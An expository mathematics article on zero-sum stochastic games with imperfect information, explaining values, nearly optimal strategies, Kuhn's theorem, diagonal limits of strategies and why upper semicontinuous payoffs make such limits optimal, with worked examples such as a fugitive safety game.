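# When optimal strategies exist in zero-sum stochastic games with imperfect information: limits of nearly optimal strategies

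## The game, its histories and what "optimal" means

In a zero-sum stochastic game, two players move through a succession of states in stages. At each stage both players choose an action, and the two actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. One player, the minimiser, pays the other, the maximiser, an amount that depends on how the game went, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley defined the model in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists, evolutionary biologists and computer scientists have since used it. In computer science, one player often represents a program and the other an environment that may behave in the worst possible way for the program.

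Much of the theory concerns games that never end. In such a game, a player may have strategies that come within a thousandth or a millionth of the least upper bound of what they can guarantee, but none that reaches it. A natural way to look for an optimal strategy is to take a sequence of ever better strategies and pass to a limit. Whether the limit is optimal depends on what the players observe, how many choices they have and how events in the distant future affect the payoff.

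### One stage of play

*On Values of Repeated Games with Signals* (Gimbert, Renault and colleagues, 2016) sets out the model in a general form. Chance first jointly draws a state x₁, a signal c₁ for the maximiser and a signal d₁ for the minimiser. Each player sees only his own signal. The maximiser then picks an action i₁ and the minimiser an action j₁, simultaneously and independently, each from his own finite set. Chance draws a new state x₂ and new signals c₂ and d₂, with probabilities that depend on x₁, i₁ and j₁, and the next stage begins. Each draw has finitely many possible outcomes, so only finitely many sequences of events are possible up to any given stage.

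The signals encode all assumptions about information. If both players' signals contain the new state and the two actions just played, the result is Shapley's original model. If the signals contain the actions but the state never changes, and a player may not know which state it is, the result is a repeated game with incomplete information. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) calls a game "state-blind" if the state keeps changing and the players see each other's actions but learn nothing more about the state. Sorin's *Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* studies games in which one player knows the state and the other has only beliefs about it, which he updates using public signals.

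### Two meanings of "imperfect information"

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, the players take turns and each sees everything that came before. The term "imperfect information" can refer to either of two very different departures from this.

Simultaneous choice is a mild departure from perfect information. In Blackwell (1996), *Games with Infinitely Many Moves and Slightly Imperfect Information*, both players choose at the same time from finite sets, and each then learns what the other chose. The only thing a player doesn't know when choosing is the opponent's current action. Computer scientists call such games concurrent, and call a game turn-based if only one player chooses in each state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* draws this distinction at the outset. Even this small amount of missing information gives players a reason to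 randomise. Suppose each player shows one side of a coin, and the maximiser receives 1 if the sides match and 0 if they do not. If the maximiser settles on heads, the minimiser can show tails and hold the payoff to 0, but tossing the coin gives the maximiser an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever the minimiser does.

Private signals depart further from perfect information than simultaneous moves do. If everything is revealed after each simultaneous move, both players have the same record of the past, and the rest of the game is a new game that starts from that record. With private signals, the players generally have no common record, and their ignorance can last for the whole game. The maximiser may be unsure of the state, of what the minimiser believes about the state, of what the minimiser believes about the maximiser's beliefs, and so on. A theorem about simultaneous moves therefore does not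 by itself apply to games with private signals, some of which do not even have a value.

### Own histories, strategies and probabilities

Before acting at stage n, the maximiser knows his own history c₁, i₁, c₂, i₂, …, cₙ, which records his signals and actions. The minimiser's own history is d₁, j₁, d₂, j₂, …, dₙ. A behaviour strategy gives the probability of each action after each of the player's own histories. It can depend on the state and the opponent's actions only through what the player's signals reveal about them. A player who sees the state can use a stationary strategy, in which the probabilities depend only on the current state.

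Take a strategy σ for the maximiser and a strategy τ for the minimiser. A finite history h that runs up to and including the actions of stage n then has a probability which splits into three factors:

P(h) = C(h) × S(h) × T(h)

- C(h) is chance's part: the probability of the initial triple (x₁, c₁, d₁), times the probability of each later triple (xₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁) given xₜ, iₜ and jₜ.
- S(h) is the maximiser's part: the product, over the n stages, of the probability that σ gives to iₜ at the own history c₁, i₁, …, cₜ.
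- T(h) is the minimiser's part: the corresponding product for τ and the actions jₜ.

For example, suppose a coin lies under a cup, heads or tails with equal probability. The maximiser gets a glimpse of the coin that is right with probability 3/4, and the minimiser sees nothing. The maximiser then bets or passes while the minimiser doubles or holds. Let σ bet with probability 0.8 after a glimpse of heads, and let τ double with probability 0.5. The history "coin heads, glimpse heads, bet, double" has probability (1/2 × 3/4) × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.15. The history "coin tails, glimpse heads, bet, double" has probability (1/2 × 1/4) × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.05. The factor 0.8 must be the same in both because the maximiser cannot tell the two situations apart.

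The probability of any finite history is therefore a product involving only finitely many of the numbers that make up σ. Together, the probabilities of all finite histories determine a single probability distribution over plays, where a play is an infinite run of the game with all its states, signals and actions.

### Payoffs

A payoff function assigns a number to every play, and the players care about its expected value. The function may depend on things that neither player ever observes, such as a hidden state. It has to be bounded and measurable in the technical sense (Borel) that makes its expected value well defined, a condition that every payoff of practical interest meets. Many payoffs start from a stage reward gₜ, a number that depends on the state and the two actions at stage t. Five payoffs cover most of the theory:

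- Finite horizon: the average reward over the first N stages, (g₁ + … + g_N)/N, with N fixed in advance.
- Discounted: λ[g₁ + (1 − λ)g₂ + (1 − λ)²g₃ + …], for a fixed λ between 0 and 1.
- Reachability: 1 if the play ever enters a target state, and 0 otherwise.
- Safety: 1 if the play never enters a bad state, and 0 otherwise.
- Limsup of average payoff: the highest level to which the running average (g₁ + … + g_N)/N keeps returning, or keeps coming arbitrarily close, as N grows.

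Reachability and safety are the same game seen from opposite sides, since the minimiser wants to avoid the states that the maximiser wants to reach. Some authors score safety as 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which subtracts 1 from every payoff and does not change the game strategically. The five objectives differ considerably in how suddenly the payoff can change between plays that agree for a very long time, and the relevant property is called semicontinuity.

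### Guarantee, value and optimal strategy

E(σ, τ) is the expected payoff when the maximiser uses strategy σ and the minimiser uses strategy τ. The guarantee of σ is its worst-case expected payoff, the infimum of E(σ, τ) over all τ, and the maxmin is the supremum of these guarantees over all σ. For the minimiser, the worst case is a high payoff, so the guarantee of τ is the supremum of E(σ, τ) over all σ, and the minmax is the infimum of these guarantees over all τ.

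The maxmin never exceeds the minmax, because for any pair of strategies σ and τ, the guarantee of σ is at most E(σ, τ), which is at most the guarantee of τ. When the maxmin and minmax are equal, that number v is the value of the game. A strategy of the maximiser is ε-optimal if its guarantee is at least v − ε, and optimal if its guarantee is v. A strategy of the minimiser is ε-optimal if its guarantee is at most v + ε, and optimal if its guarantee is v.

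Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026) remark in *Beyond Optimality* that "sup-inf" would be more accurate than the "max" and "min" in these names, since in general no strategy is guaranteed to attain the supremum or the infimum. Blackwell's definition of a "determined" game avoids this problem by requiring strategies only to approximate the value, not to attain it. A game in which the maximiser either wins or loses is determined if there is a number v such that, for every ε > 0, the maximiser has a strategy that wins with probability at least v − ε against every strategy of the minimiser, and the minimiser has one that keeps the maximiser's probability of winning to at most v + ε against every strategy of the maximiser.

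A game can have a value but no optimal strategy even when only one player makes choices. Suppose the maximiser names a positive integer n and receives 1 − 1/n, while the minimiser has nothing to do. The value is 1, and for any ε > 0, naming an integer of at least 1/ε is ε-optimal, but no integer gives 1. Randomising does not help, because if the maximiser names n with probability pₙ, his expected payoff is 1 minus the sum of all the pₙ/n, and that sum is always positive. An optimal strategy can also fail to exist when the maximiser has complete information and only two actions at each stage. Suppose he says "wait" or "stop" at each stage, and receives 1 − 1/n if he first stops at stage n and 0 if he never stops. He can then get as close to 1 as he likes by stopping late enough, but no strategy gives him 1.

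Whether a game has a value, whether the maximiser can attain it, and whether the minimiser can attain it are three separate questions. In the integer game, the minimiser trivially attains the value and the maximiser cannot. If the minimiser chooses n instead and the payoff is 1/n, the maximiser trivially attains the value and the minimiser cannot. In a third game, both players name integers at once, the maximiser m and the minimiser n, and the payoff is 1/n − 1/m. Naming m guarantees the maximiser at least −1/m, and naming n guarantees that the minimiser loses at most 1/n. The value is therefore 0, and neither player can attain it, even by randomising. If the player with the larger integer wins instead, the game has no value, as Blackwell notes.

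These examples are artificial, but the same asymmetries occur in ordinary games with finitely many states and actions. Shapley's discounted game with visible states has a value, and both players have optimal stationary strategies (*Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games*, 2018). Discounted games with private signals on finite sets also have a value, according to *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015). Asadi and colleagues report that reachability games with simultaneous moves always have a value and that the minimiser always has an optimal strategy, though the maximiser may have none. In safety games the roles are reversed. Blackwell had noted the minimiser's advantage for every "open" winning condition, meaning one where any win is already settled after finitely many moves.

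Nearly optimal strategies guarantee an expected payoff as close to the value as one likes, but the difference between optimal and nearly optimal can still matter. In a reachability game of value 1, an optimal strategy reaches the target with probability 1. Without one, the maximiser has to accept some chance of failure, which can be chosen in advance to be as small as desired. Computer scientists call the first situation almost-sure winning and the second limit-sure winning. The difference also matters when testing whether the maximiser can guarantee a threshold α. Some strategy guarantees α whenever the value is above α, but if the value equals α, only an optimal strategy does.

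The opponent may also be unable to attain an infimum. In the earlier game where the minimiser names n and pays 1/n, the value is 0, yet the maximiser, who does nothing, always receives more than 0. Asadi and colleagues call a strategy hyperoptimal if it yields strictly more than the value against every strategy of the opponent, even though the opponent may be able to get arbitrarily close to the value. When one player has such a strategy, the other cannot have an optimal one. The converse is false, because they construct a game in which the minimiser has no optimal strategy and the maximiser has no hyperoptimal strategy.

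### Randomising once or at every history

A player using a behaviour strategy randomises afresh at each own history. He could instead do all his randomising before the game starts, by drawing a complete plan at random and then following it. Each plan specifies one action for every own history, and a probability distribution over plans is called a mixed strategy.

Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent when the player has perfect recall. Two strategies are equivalent here if they give every finite history the same probability, whatever the opponent does. Perfect recall means that the rules let each player "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices" (Kuhn, quoted in Foo and Schipper, 2025, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*). This is much weaker than perfect information, because it concerns only the player's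 own past.

To turn a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy, the player keeps, at each own history, only the plans that would have made him act as he has, given the signals he received. He then plays each action with probability equal to the share of the remaining plans that prescribe it next, weighted by their original probabilities. Recall matters because a player who had forgotten his earlier signals or actions could not tell which plans remain. To turn a behaviour strategy into a mixed strategy, the player draws in advance the outcome of every lottery that the behaviour strategy might call for, one for each own history, and records the results as a plan.

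A player who can wait or stop at each stage might use a mixed strategy that chooses "never stop" with probability 1/2 and "stop at stage n" with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To convert this into a behaviour strategy, we find the probability that he stops at stage n if he reaches it. The remaining plans then have total weight 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ, and the plan to stop now has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so he stops with probability 1/(2ⁿ + 2), which is 1/4 at the first stage, then 1/6, 1/10, 1/18. Written this way, the strategy looks complicated and requires the player to keep count of the stages for ever. But he can play the same strategy by secretly tossing a fair coin once to decide between never stopping and stopping with probability 1/2 at every stage. Asadi and colleagues build hyperoptimal strategies from such coin tosses, and regard the apparent need for unlimited memory as an artefact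 of writing strategies history by history.

Kuhn also proved a converse, that a player must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Foo and Schipper observe that most textbooks leave this out. Aumann's *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964) extended the comparison of mixed and behaviour strategies to infinite games. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) proves both directions for players who choose from a continuum of actions.

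Kuhn's theorem lets a proof use either behaviour or mixed strategies, whichever is more convenient. Behaviour strategies give a probability for each action at each own history, so a proof can take limits there, while mixed strategies can be averaged, as the minimax theorems require. With a finite horizon, averaging is enough to prove that a value and optimal strategies exist, even under private signals. Only finitely many own histories can arise, so each player has finitely many plans that differ in their effect on play, and the expected payoffs for all pairs of plans form a finite matrix. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such matrix has a value and both players have optimal mixed strategies, which Kuhn's theorem converts into behaviour strategies. In an endless game, a player with only two actions at each stage already has uncountably many plans, so the payoffs no longer fit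 in a finite matrix and a proof that optimal strategies exist needs a different argument.

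## Taking the limit of strategies one history at a time

If an endless game has value v, the maximiser has, for every n, a strategy σₙ that guarantees v − 1/n. The sequence of these strategies may not converge, but if the maximiser has finitely many actions and countably many own histories, it has a subsequence whose action probabilities converge at every own history. This history-by-history limit is the natural candidate for an optimal strategy. Constructing it from the sequence does not use the payoff function.

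### Thinning the sequence

A player with C possible signals and I possible actions has Cⁿ × Iⁿ⁻¹ own histories at stage n. With two signals and two actions, there are 2 at stage 1, 8 at stage 2 and 32 at stage 3. Each stage has finitely many own histories, so we can list them all as u₁, u₂, u₃, …, starting with those of stage 1, then those of stage 2, and so on.

At u₁, the strategy σₙ assigns a probability to each of the I actions. These probabilities form a point in a simplex, the set of all lists of I non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A simplex is closed and bounded, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem every sequence of points in it has a convergent subsequence. There is therefore an infinite set N₁ of indices n along which the probabilities at u₁ converge. By the same theorem, N₁ has an infinite subset N₂ along which the probabilities at u₂ also converge. Those at u₁ still converge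 to the same limit along N₂, because every subsequence of a convergent sequence has the same limit as the full sequence. Continuing down the list gives a chain of infinite sets N₁ ⊇ N₂ ⊇ N₃ ⊇ ….

There may be no index that is kept at every step. Suppose the player has two actions, a and b, and let σₙ play a at stage k if the k-th binary digit of n, counted from the right, is 1, and b if it is 0. At stage 1 the strategies alternate between a and b, so we can keep the even n, for which σₙ plays b. At stage 2 the remaining strategies alternate again, so we can keep the multiples of 4. After k steps only the multiples of 2ᵏ are left, and no positive integer is a multiple of every power of 2.

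The remedy is to take one index from each set. Hanche-Olsen (2024), in *Diagonals without tears*, takes the smallest member of N₁, the second smallest member of N₂, the third smallest member of N₃, and so on. In the binary example this gives 2, 8, 24, 64, 160, …. The chosen indices increase, and from the m-th one onwards they all belong to N_m. Apart from finitely many terms at the start, which cannot affect a limit, the diagonal sequence is thus a subsequence of every thinned sequence, so it converges at every own history. In the example it converges to the strategy that always plays b.

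Other choices would have given other limits. If at each step we keep the strategies that play a at that step, the limit is the strategy that always plays a. By choosing which half to keep each time, we can get any infinite sequence of a's and b's, so a sequence of strategies can have a great many limits.

Any limit σ* is a behaviour strategy. Its probabilities at each own history are non-negative, and they add up to 1 because the limit of a finite sum is the sum of the limits. (This can fail with infinitely many actions. If σₙ assigns probability 1 to the integer n, the probability of each fixed integer tends to 0.) The strategy σ* also uses only information the player has, because it assigns one set of probabilities to each own history.

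### Strategies as points of a compact space

Topology gives a shorter version of the same argument. A behaviour strategy consists of one point from the simplex at each own history, so the set of all strategies is a product of countably many simplexes. Each simplex is compact, so by Tychonoff's theorem the product is also compact, in the topology where convergence means convergence in each factor. Because the product is countable, this topology also comes from a distance, defined by multiplying the largest difference between two strategies' action probabilities at u_k by 2⁻ᵏ and summing over all k. In a space with a distance, compactness is equivalent to every sequence having a convergent subsequence, so every sequence of strategies has one.

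nLab's *sequentially compact topological space* uses nested subsequences to prove directly that a countable product of sequentially compact spaces is sequentially compact. This can fail with uncountably many factors. The page also gives an uncountable product of two-point sets that is compact but contains a sequence with no convergent subsequence.

The distance also shows how little weight this topology gives to the distant future. Two strategies are less than a millionth apart if they agree at the first twenty own histories on the list, even if they do opposite things at all the others.

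Nowak (1984), in *Approximation Theorems for Zero-Sum Nonstationary Stochastic Games*, applies Tychonoff's theorem to the minimiser's strategies in games with simultaneous moves. The minimiser has finitely many actions at each stage, but there may be countably many states and the maximiser may have countably many actions. There are still only countably many histories up to any stage, which is enough for the argument. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, carry out the construction with private signals. In their game, an agent acts on reports about the state, and an adversary who knows the true state may distort them within set limits. The agent's history contains the reports and his own actions, while the adversary's also contains the true states.

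Both proofs start from an optimal strategy of the N-stage game for each N = 1, 2, 3, …, rather than from nearly optimal strategies of the endless game. After stage N, the player may do anything. These arbitrary choices do not affect the limit, because each of the player's own histories falls within the first N stages for all but finitely many N.

### What converges

Fix a strategy τ for the opponent. The probability of a finite history h is C(h) × S(h) × T(h), and only the player's factor S(h) changes along the sequence. S(h) is a product of finitely many action probabilities, each of which converges, so the probability of h under σₙ and τ converges to its probability under σ* and τ. In the game with the coin under the cup, for example, if the probability of betting after a glimpse of heads tends to 0.8 and the minimiser doubles half the time, the probability of "coin heads, glimpse heads,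 bet, double" tends to 0.15. The same subsequence works against every τ because its choice did not depend on τ.

When there are finitely many signals and actions, the error also has a bound that holds against all opponents at once. Let δ be the largest difference, over the own histories of the first N stages, between the probabilities that σₙ and σ* give to any set of actions. Imagine two copies of the game that share their random draws as far as possible, with the player using σₙ in one and σ* in the other. The draws can be arranged so that, at each stage, copies that have been identical so far diverge with probability at most δ. The copies therefore differ within N stages with probability at most Nδ, so the probability of any event determined by stage N changes by at most Nδ. Since there are only finitely many own histories in those N stages, δ tends to 0. Kaplowitz and colleagues instead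 get continuity over N stages by observing that the expected payoff is a polynomial in finitely many action probabilities.

When the set of states or the set of the opponent's actions is countably infinite, there can be infinitely many histories at a single stage. Even if the probability of each history converges, the limits could then add up to less than 1. For example, a distribution that puts all its weight on the integer n tends to 0 at every integer as n grows. Here the limits do add up to 1, because they are the probabilities that σ* and τ generate. Some finite set of N-stage histories therefore has probability at least 0.99 under σ* and τ. For large n the same set has probability at least 0.98 under σₙ and τ, which leaves at most 0.02 for all the other histories. The same argument works with any number below 1 in place of 0.99, so the probability of every event settled by stage N converges,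 and so does the expected value of every bounded payoff that depends only on the first N stages.

Taking the limit one history at a time loses the bound that holds against all opponents at once. Suppose the maximiser names a positive integer k, and the minimiser hears it and then either accepts, paying 0, or refuses, paying 1. Let the minimiser's n-th strategy refuse only when k = n. Each k is refused by only one strategy in the sequence, so the limit strategy never refuses. Against a maximiser who names k with probability p_k, the n-th strategy pays p_n on average, which tends to 0, the amount the limit strategy pays. But a maximiser who knows n can name n and collect 1, so every strategy in the sequence has guarantee 1, although their limit has guarantee 0.

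If the maximiser receives 2ᵏ instead of 1 when the minimiser refuses k, even the expected payoff against a fixed opponent can fail to converge to the payoff under the limit strategy. A maximiser who names k with probability 2⁻ᵏ receives 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 on average against the n-th strategy, for every n, but 0 against the limit. Nowak allows payoffs like this, with a lower bound but no upper bound, and so proves only a one-sided result for finite horizons. Against a fixed opponent, the expected payoff under the minimiser's limit strategy is at most the lower limit of the expected payoffs along the sequence, which is the direction that matters to the minimiser.

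### What need not converge

Everything so far concerns events settled by some fixed stage. For events that can happen arbitrarily late, convergence can fail completely, even with a single player and two actions, a and b. Suppose the n-th strategy plays a with probability 1/n and b otherwise, independently at every stage. At each own history, the probability of a tends to 0 as n grows, so the limit strategy never plays a. But for every n, the player eventually plays a with probability 1, because the probability of avoiding it for N stages is (1 − 1/n)ᴺ, which tends to 0 as N grows.

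Now suppose the payoff is 0.9ᵗ if a is first played at stage t, and 0 if a is never played. Summing over t gives an expected payoff of 9/(n + 9), which does converge to the limit strategy's payoff of 0.

| Strategy | Chance of a within 100 stages | Chance of ever playing a | Expected payoff if the first a pays 0.9ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10 | 0.99997 | 1 | 0.474 |
| n = 100 | 0.634 | 1 | 0.083 |
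| n = 1000 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.009 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player waits n stages on average for the first a, so the wait grows with n, and in the limit the player never plays a. The bound Nδ is N/n here. For a fixed N it tends to 0 as n increases, so the second column does too. But the bound grows with N, so it gives no information about the whole endless game. The probability of playing a within N stages tends to 1 if N goes to infinity before n, and to 0 if n goes first.

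The discounted payoff does not have this problem because late events hardly affect it. If the player first plays a after stage 44, the payoff is less than 0.01, so the expected payoff is always within 0.01 of the part from the first 44 stages, which converges. The same argument works for any smaller error with a later cut-off. Kaplowitz and colleagues, who number the stages from 0, use such a cut-off for rewards of size at most R and a discount factor γ. Whatever the two players do, the rewards from stage N onwards contribute at most Rγᴺ/(1 − γ). The expected discounted payoff therefore varies continuously with both players' strategies.

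### Which properties pass to the limit

If the strategies in the subsequence are pure, so is their limit. Their action probabilities are all 0 or 1, and a sequence of 0s and 1s converges only if it is eventually constant. At each own history, the limit therefore prescribes the same action as all but finitely many strategies in the subsequence.

If every σₙ is stationary, the limit is too. Each σₙ then uses the same action probabilities at any two of the player's histories that end in the same state, and the limit inherits this property. The construction is easier for stationary strategies when there are finitely many states, because the action probabilities at those states describe the whole strategy and we need to take subsequences only finitely many times.

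This does not help if the nearly optimal strategies are not stationary. In an example by Nowak, the state alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the players do, and only the minimiser chooses between two actions, also labelled 0 and 1. Starting from state 0, he receives 1 if he plays action 1 at stage 3 and action 0 at every other stage, and otherwise the payoff is 0. He can do that, so an optimal strategy exists. But the state at stage 3 is the same as at stages 1, 5, 7 and so on. Every stationary strategy therefore earns him exactly 0, because it either never plays action 1 in that state, and so does not play it at stage 3, or plays it there with positive probability, and so is certain to play it at some wrong stage too.

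More generally, the limit keeps any property of the strategies that can be written as a collection of equations and weak inequalities, each involving finitely many action probabilities. Strict inequalities may fail in the limit. In the 1/n example, each strategy plays action a with positive probability at every own history, but the limit never plays it.

A finite-memory strategy can be carried out by a device with K internal states. The current state determines the action probabilities, and each new signal and action determines the next state. If K is the same for every strategy in the sequence and there are finitely many signals, then there are finitely many possible rules for updating the state, so at least one rule occurs infinitely often. We can take a subsequence that uses this rule and along which the action probabilities converge at each of the K states. The limit strategy then also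 needs at most K states.

If K grows, the limit may need infinite memory. In a game that Asadi and colleagues discuss, one player holds a single snowball and the other hides behind a rock, hoping to run home dry. The thrower can throw with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. Against this strategy, the runner can bring his chance of getting home dry as close to 1 as he likes by waiting long enough, but he cannot make it equal to 1. If he waits for the throw before running, the thrower never throws with probability about 0.578, and he then stays behind the rock forever. This cannot happen against a finite-memory strategy, because the runner always has a best response to one.

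Suppose the thrower follows his strategy for only N rounds and never throws after that. Each shortened strategy needs only enough memory to count to N, and as N grows, these strategies converge to the original at every own history. Against any of them, the runner can be certain of getting home dry by hiding for N rounds and then running. Here the limit is better for the thrower than every strategy in the sequence, whereas the usual worry is that the limit will be worse.

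### Existence without an algorithm

The proof does not specify which subsequence to take. For numbers between 0 and 1, the usual argument cuts the interval in half, keeps a half that contains infinitely many terms, and repeats. Finitely many terms are not enough to identify such a half. In the binary-digit example, we can compute what σₙ does at any stage, yet every infinite sequence of a's and b's is the limit of some subsequence. Most of these sequences cannot be computed by any algorithm, because there are uncountably many sequences and only countably many algorithms.

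Brattka, Gherardi and Marcone (2011), in *The Bolzano-Weierstrass Theorem is the Jump of Weak König's Lemma*, measure exactly how far finding a limit of a subsequence is from being computable. They treat theorems as problems and ask which problems one could solve given a black box for another. Weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree of finite 0–1 sequences has an infinite branch, already corresponds to a problem that no algorithm solves in general. Finding a limit of a subsequence is strictly harder. It is equally hard for a bounded sequence of real numbers and for a sequence of infinite 0–1 sequences, so dealing with infinitely many own histories at once is no harder than dealing with one.

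No other proof could give a general method for computing optimal strategies, even for games of perfect information, as Le Roux and Pauly (2014) show in *Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games*. In their simplest construction, only one player acts. He chooses 0 or 1 at every stage and wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a given closed set. Equivalently, he must never leave a given infinite tree, so this is a safety game with infinitely many states. He can win by following any infinite branch, but some computable infinite trees have no computable infinite branch. Randomising would not help him, because if a computable behaviour strategy won with probability 1, a computer could trace an infinite branch by always choosing an action to which the strategy gives probability above 1/3.

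Nearly optimal strategies are often much easier to find. Kaplowitz and colleagues use limits of strategies to prove that optimal strategies exist in their discounted game, but they compute nearly optimal ones with a separate search that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value and stops when the two are close enough. On random game trees of depth 10 with four actions per node, about 3.1 million states, the search took 2,200 seconds on one processor core. Every two extra levels of depth multiplied the running time by roughly 20 to 30.

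## When the limit strategy is optimal: semicontinuous payoffs

Suppose a player's strategies get better and better and converge at each of that player's own histories. The probability of any event decided by a fixed stage then converges too, but the probability of an event that can happen arbitrarily late may not. The limit strategy is still optimal if the payoff is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it cannot drop suddenly in the limit as play continues forever.

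### Upper and lower semicontinuity

Take a play p and a sequence of plays p₁, p₂, p₃, … that agree with p for longer and longer, so that for every m, all but finitely many of them share their first m stages with p. A payoff u is upper semicontinuous at p if every such sequence satisfies

lim sup u(pₙ) ≤ u(p),

which is the definition in Flesch, Herings and colleagues (2021), *Subgame Maxmin Strategies in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Tolerance Levels*. In other words, plays that follow p for ever longer cannot in the limit pay more than p. Lower semicontinuity is the mirror image, lim inf u(pₙ) ≥ u(p), and a payoff with both properties is continuous.

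An equivalent test is easier to use in proofs. Let uₘ(p) be the supremum of u over all plays that begin with the first m stages of p, which is the best payoff still possible after those stages. As m grows, fewer plays qualify, so uₘ(p) never increases, and it is always at least u(p). The payoff is upper semicontinuous at p exactly when uₘ(p) converges to u(p).

The safety payoff passes this test. If a play enters a bad state at stage k, the best payoff still possible is 0 from then on, and the play's payoff is 0. If it never enters one, the best payoff still possible is always 1, and the play's payoff is 1. But safety is not lower semicontinuous in general, because a play can match an always-safe play for any number of stages and then enter a bad state. Its payoff is then 0, while the always-safe play's payoff is 1. The reachability payoff is lower semicontinuous but, in general, not upper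 semicontinuous. Finite-horizon and discounted payoffs are continuous. The limsup of the average reward has neither property, because it depends only on the rewards after any fixed stage.

In an earlier example, a player says "wait" or "stop", receives 1 − 1/n if he stops at stage n, and gets 0 if he never stops. Upper semicontinuity fails only at the play in which he waits for ever. If that play gave him 1 instead of 0, the payoff would be upper semicontinuous and waiting for ever would be optimal. Flesch and colleagues fix a two-player version of the game in the same way.

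### Why the limit is optimal

Suppose the payoff u is bounded and upper semicontinuous and the game has value v. Let σₙ be a strategy that guarantees the maximiser at least v − 1/n. The diagonal argument gives a subsequence that converges to a strategy σ* at each of the maximiser's own histories. Fix any strategy τ of the minimiser, and write E(f; σ, τ) for the expected value of f when the players use σ and τ.

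Since uₘ is never less than u, we have for every m and n

E(uₘ; σₙ, τ) ≥ E(u; σₙ, τ) ≥ v − 1/n.

The function uₘ depends only on the first m stages, so its expected value converges as n grows along the subsequence. This gives E(uₘ; σ*, τ) ≥ v for every m. As m grows, uₘ decreases to u at every play. Since all these functions are bounded, their expected values converge by the dominated convergence theorem, so E(u; σ*, τ) ≥ v. Since τ was arbitrary, σ* guarantees v.

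The proof takes the limit first in n and then in m. For a general payoff, we could not get from the first limit to the second, because the payoff under σₙ might come later and later as n grows. Here we assign every unfinished play the best payoff it could still earn, so a strategy that postpones its payoff is not undervalued at stage m. Upper semicontinuity ensures that this assigned value converges to the play's actual payoff as m grows.

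We have to fix the minimiser's strategy τ before taking the limit because the rate of convergence may depend on τ, and the proof doesn't need a rate common to all τ. Each σₙ guarantees v − 1/n against every strategy, so the lower bound holds along the whole sequence for whichever τ we fix. If we let the minimiser pick a new reply τₙ to each σₙ, we would learn little about σ*, which we evaluate against one strategy at a time.

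The same argument shows that, for fixed τ, the expected payoff is an upper semicontinuous function of the maximiser's strategy. The guarantee is the infimum of these functions over τ, so it is also upper semicontinuous. If strategies σₙ converge to σ*, the guarantee of σₙ is at most E(u; σₙ, τ) for every τ. The upper limit of the guarantees is therefore at most E(u; σ*, τ) for every τ, and hence at most the guarantee of σ*.

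An upper semicontinuous function on a compact space attains its maximum. The maximiser therefore has a strategy that guarantees the maxmin. This holds even if the maxmin is less than the minmax and the game has no value, which can happen when players forget what they knew.

### A second proof, which also gives the value

The direct proof assumes that the value exists, or else covers only the maxmin. A proof by Nowak also shows that the value exists. He states it for lower semicontinuous payoffs and an optimal strategy of the minimiser. The proof below treats the symmetric case of upper semicontinuous payoffs and an optimal strategy of the maximiser.

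For each m, the payoff uₘ depends only on the first m stages. In the finite model, the game with this payoff therefore has a value vₘ, and the maximiser has an optimal strategy σₘ, which can be arbitrary after stage m. Since uₘ falls as m grows, so does vₘ. Let L be the limit of vₘ. Each uₘ is at least u, so each vₘ is at least the minmax of the original game, and so is L.

Choose a subsequence of these strategies that converges to σ*, and fix τ and m. For every n ≥ m in the subsequence,

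E(uₘ; σₙ, τ) ≥ E(uₙ; σₙ, τ) ≥ vₙ ≥ L.

The first inequality holds because uₙ is at most uₘ, and the second because σₙ is optimal in the n-stage game. Letting n grow gives E(uₘ; σ*, τ) ≥ L, and letting m grow gives E(u; σ*, τ) ≥ L. So σ* guarantees L, and the maxmin is at least L, which is at least the minmax. The maxmin cannot exceed the minmax, so all three are equal, L is the value, and σ* is optimal.

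A small safety game illustrates the proof. The maximiser is a fugitive in a house. Each night he stays or runs, while the minimiser either watches the road or searches the house. If he runs while the minimiser watches the road, he gets caught. If he runs during a search, he escapes for good. If he stays during a search, the minimiser catches him with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives up for good. If he stays while the minimiser watches the road, they face the same choices the next night. The payoff is 1 if the minimiser never catches him and 0 otherwise.

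In the m-night game, the fugitive wins if he is still at large after m nights. If he runs on the first night with probability p, he wins with probability p + (1 − p)/2 against a search and (1 − p)vₘ₋₁ against a watch. The best p makes these equal, which gives vₘ = vₘ₋₁/(vₘ₋₁ + 1/2), with v₀ = 1.

| Nights | Value | Chance that the fugitive runs on the first night | Chance of a search on the first night |
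|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 |
| 3 | 8/15 | 1/15 | 8/15 |
| 10 | 0.5002 | 0.0005 | 0.5002 |
| endless | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In every finite game the fugitive runs with probability 1/3 on the last night, if he gets that far. As m grows, the last night comes later and the probability of running on any fixed night tends to 0, so in the limit he never runs. Never running guarantees him 1/2, since the minimiser either never searches or searches once and finds him half the time. The values of the finite games also tend to 1/2, so this strategy is optimal.

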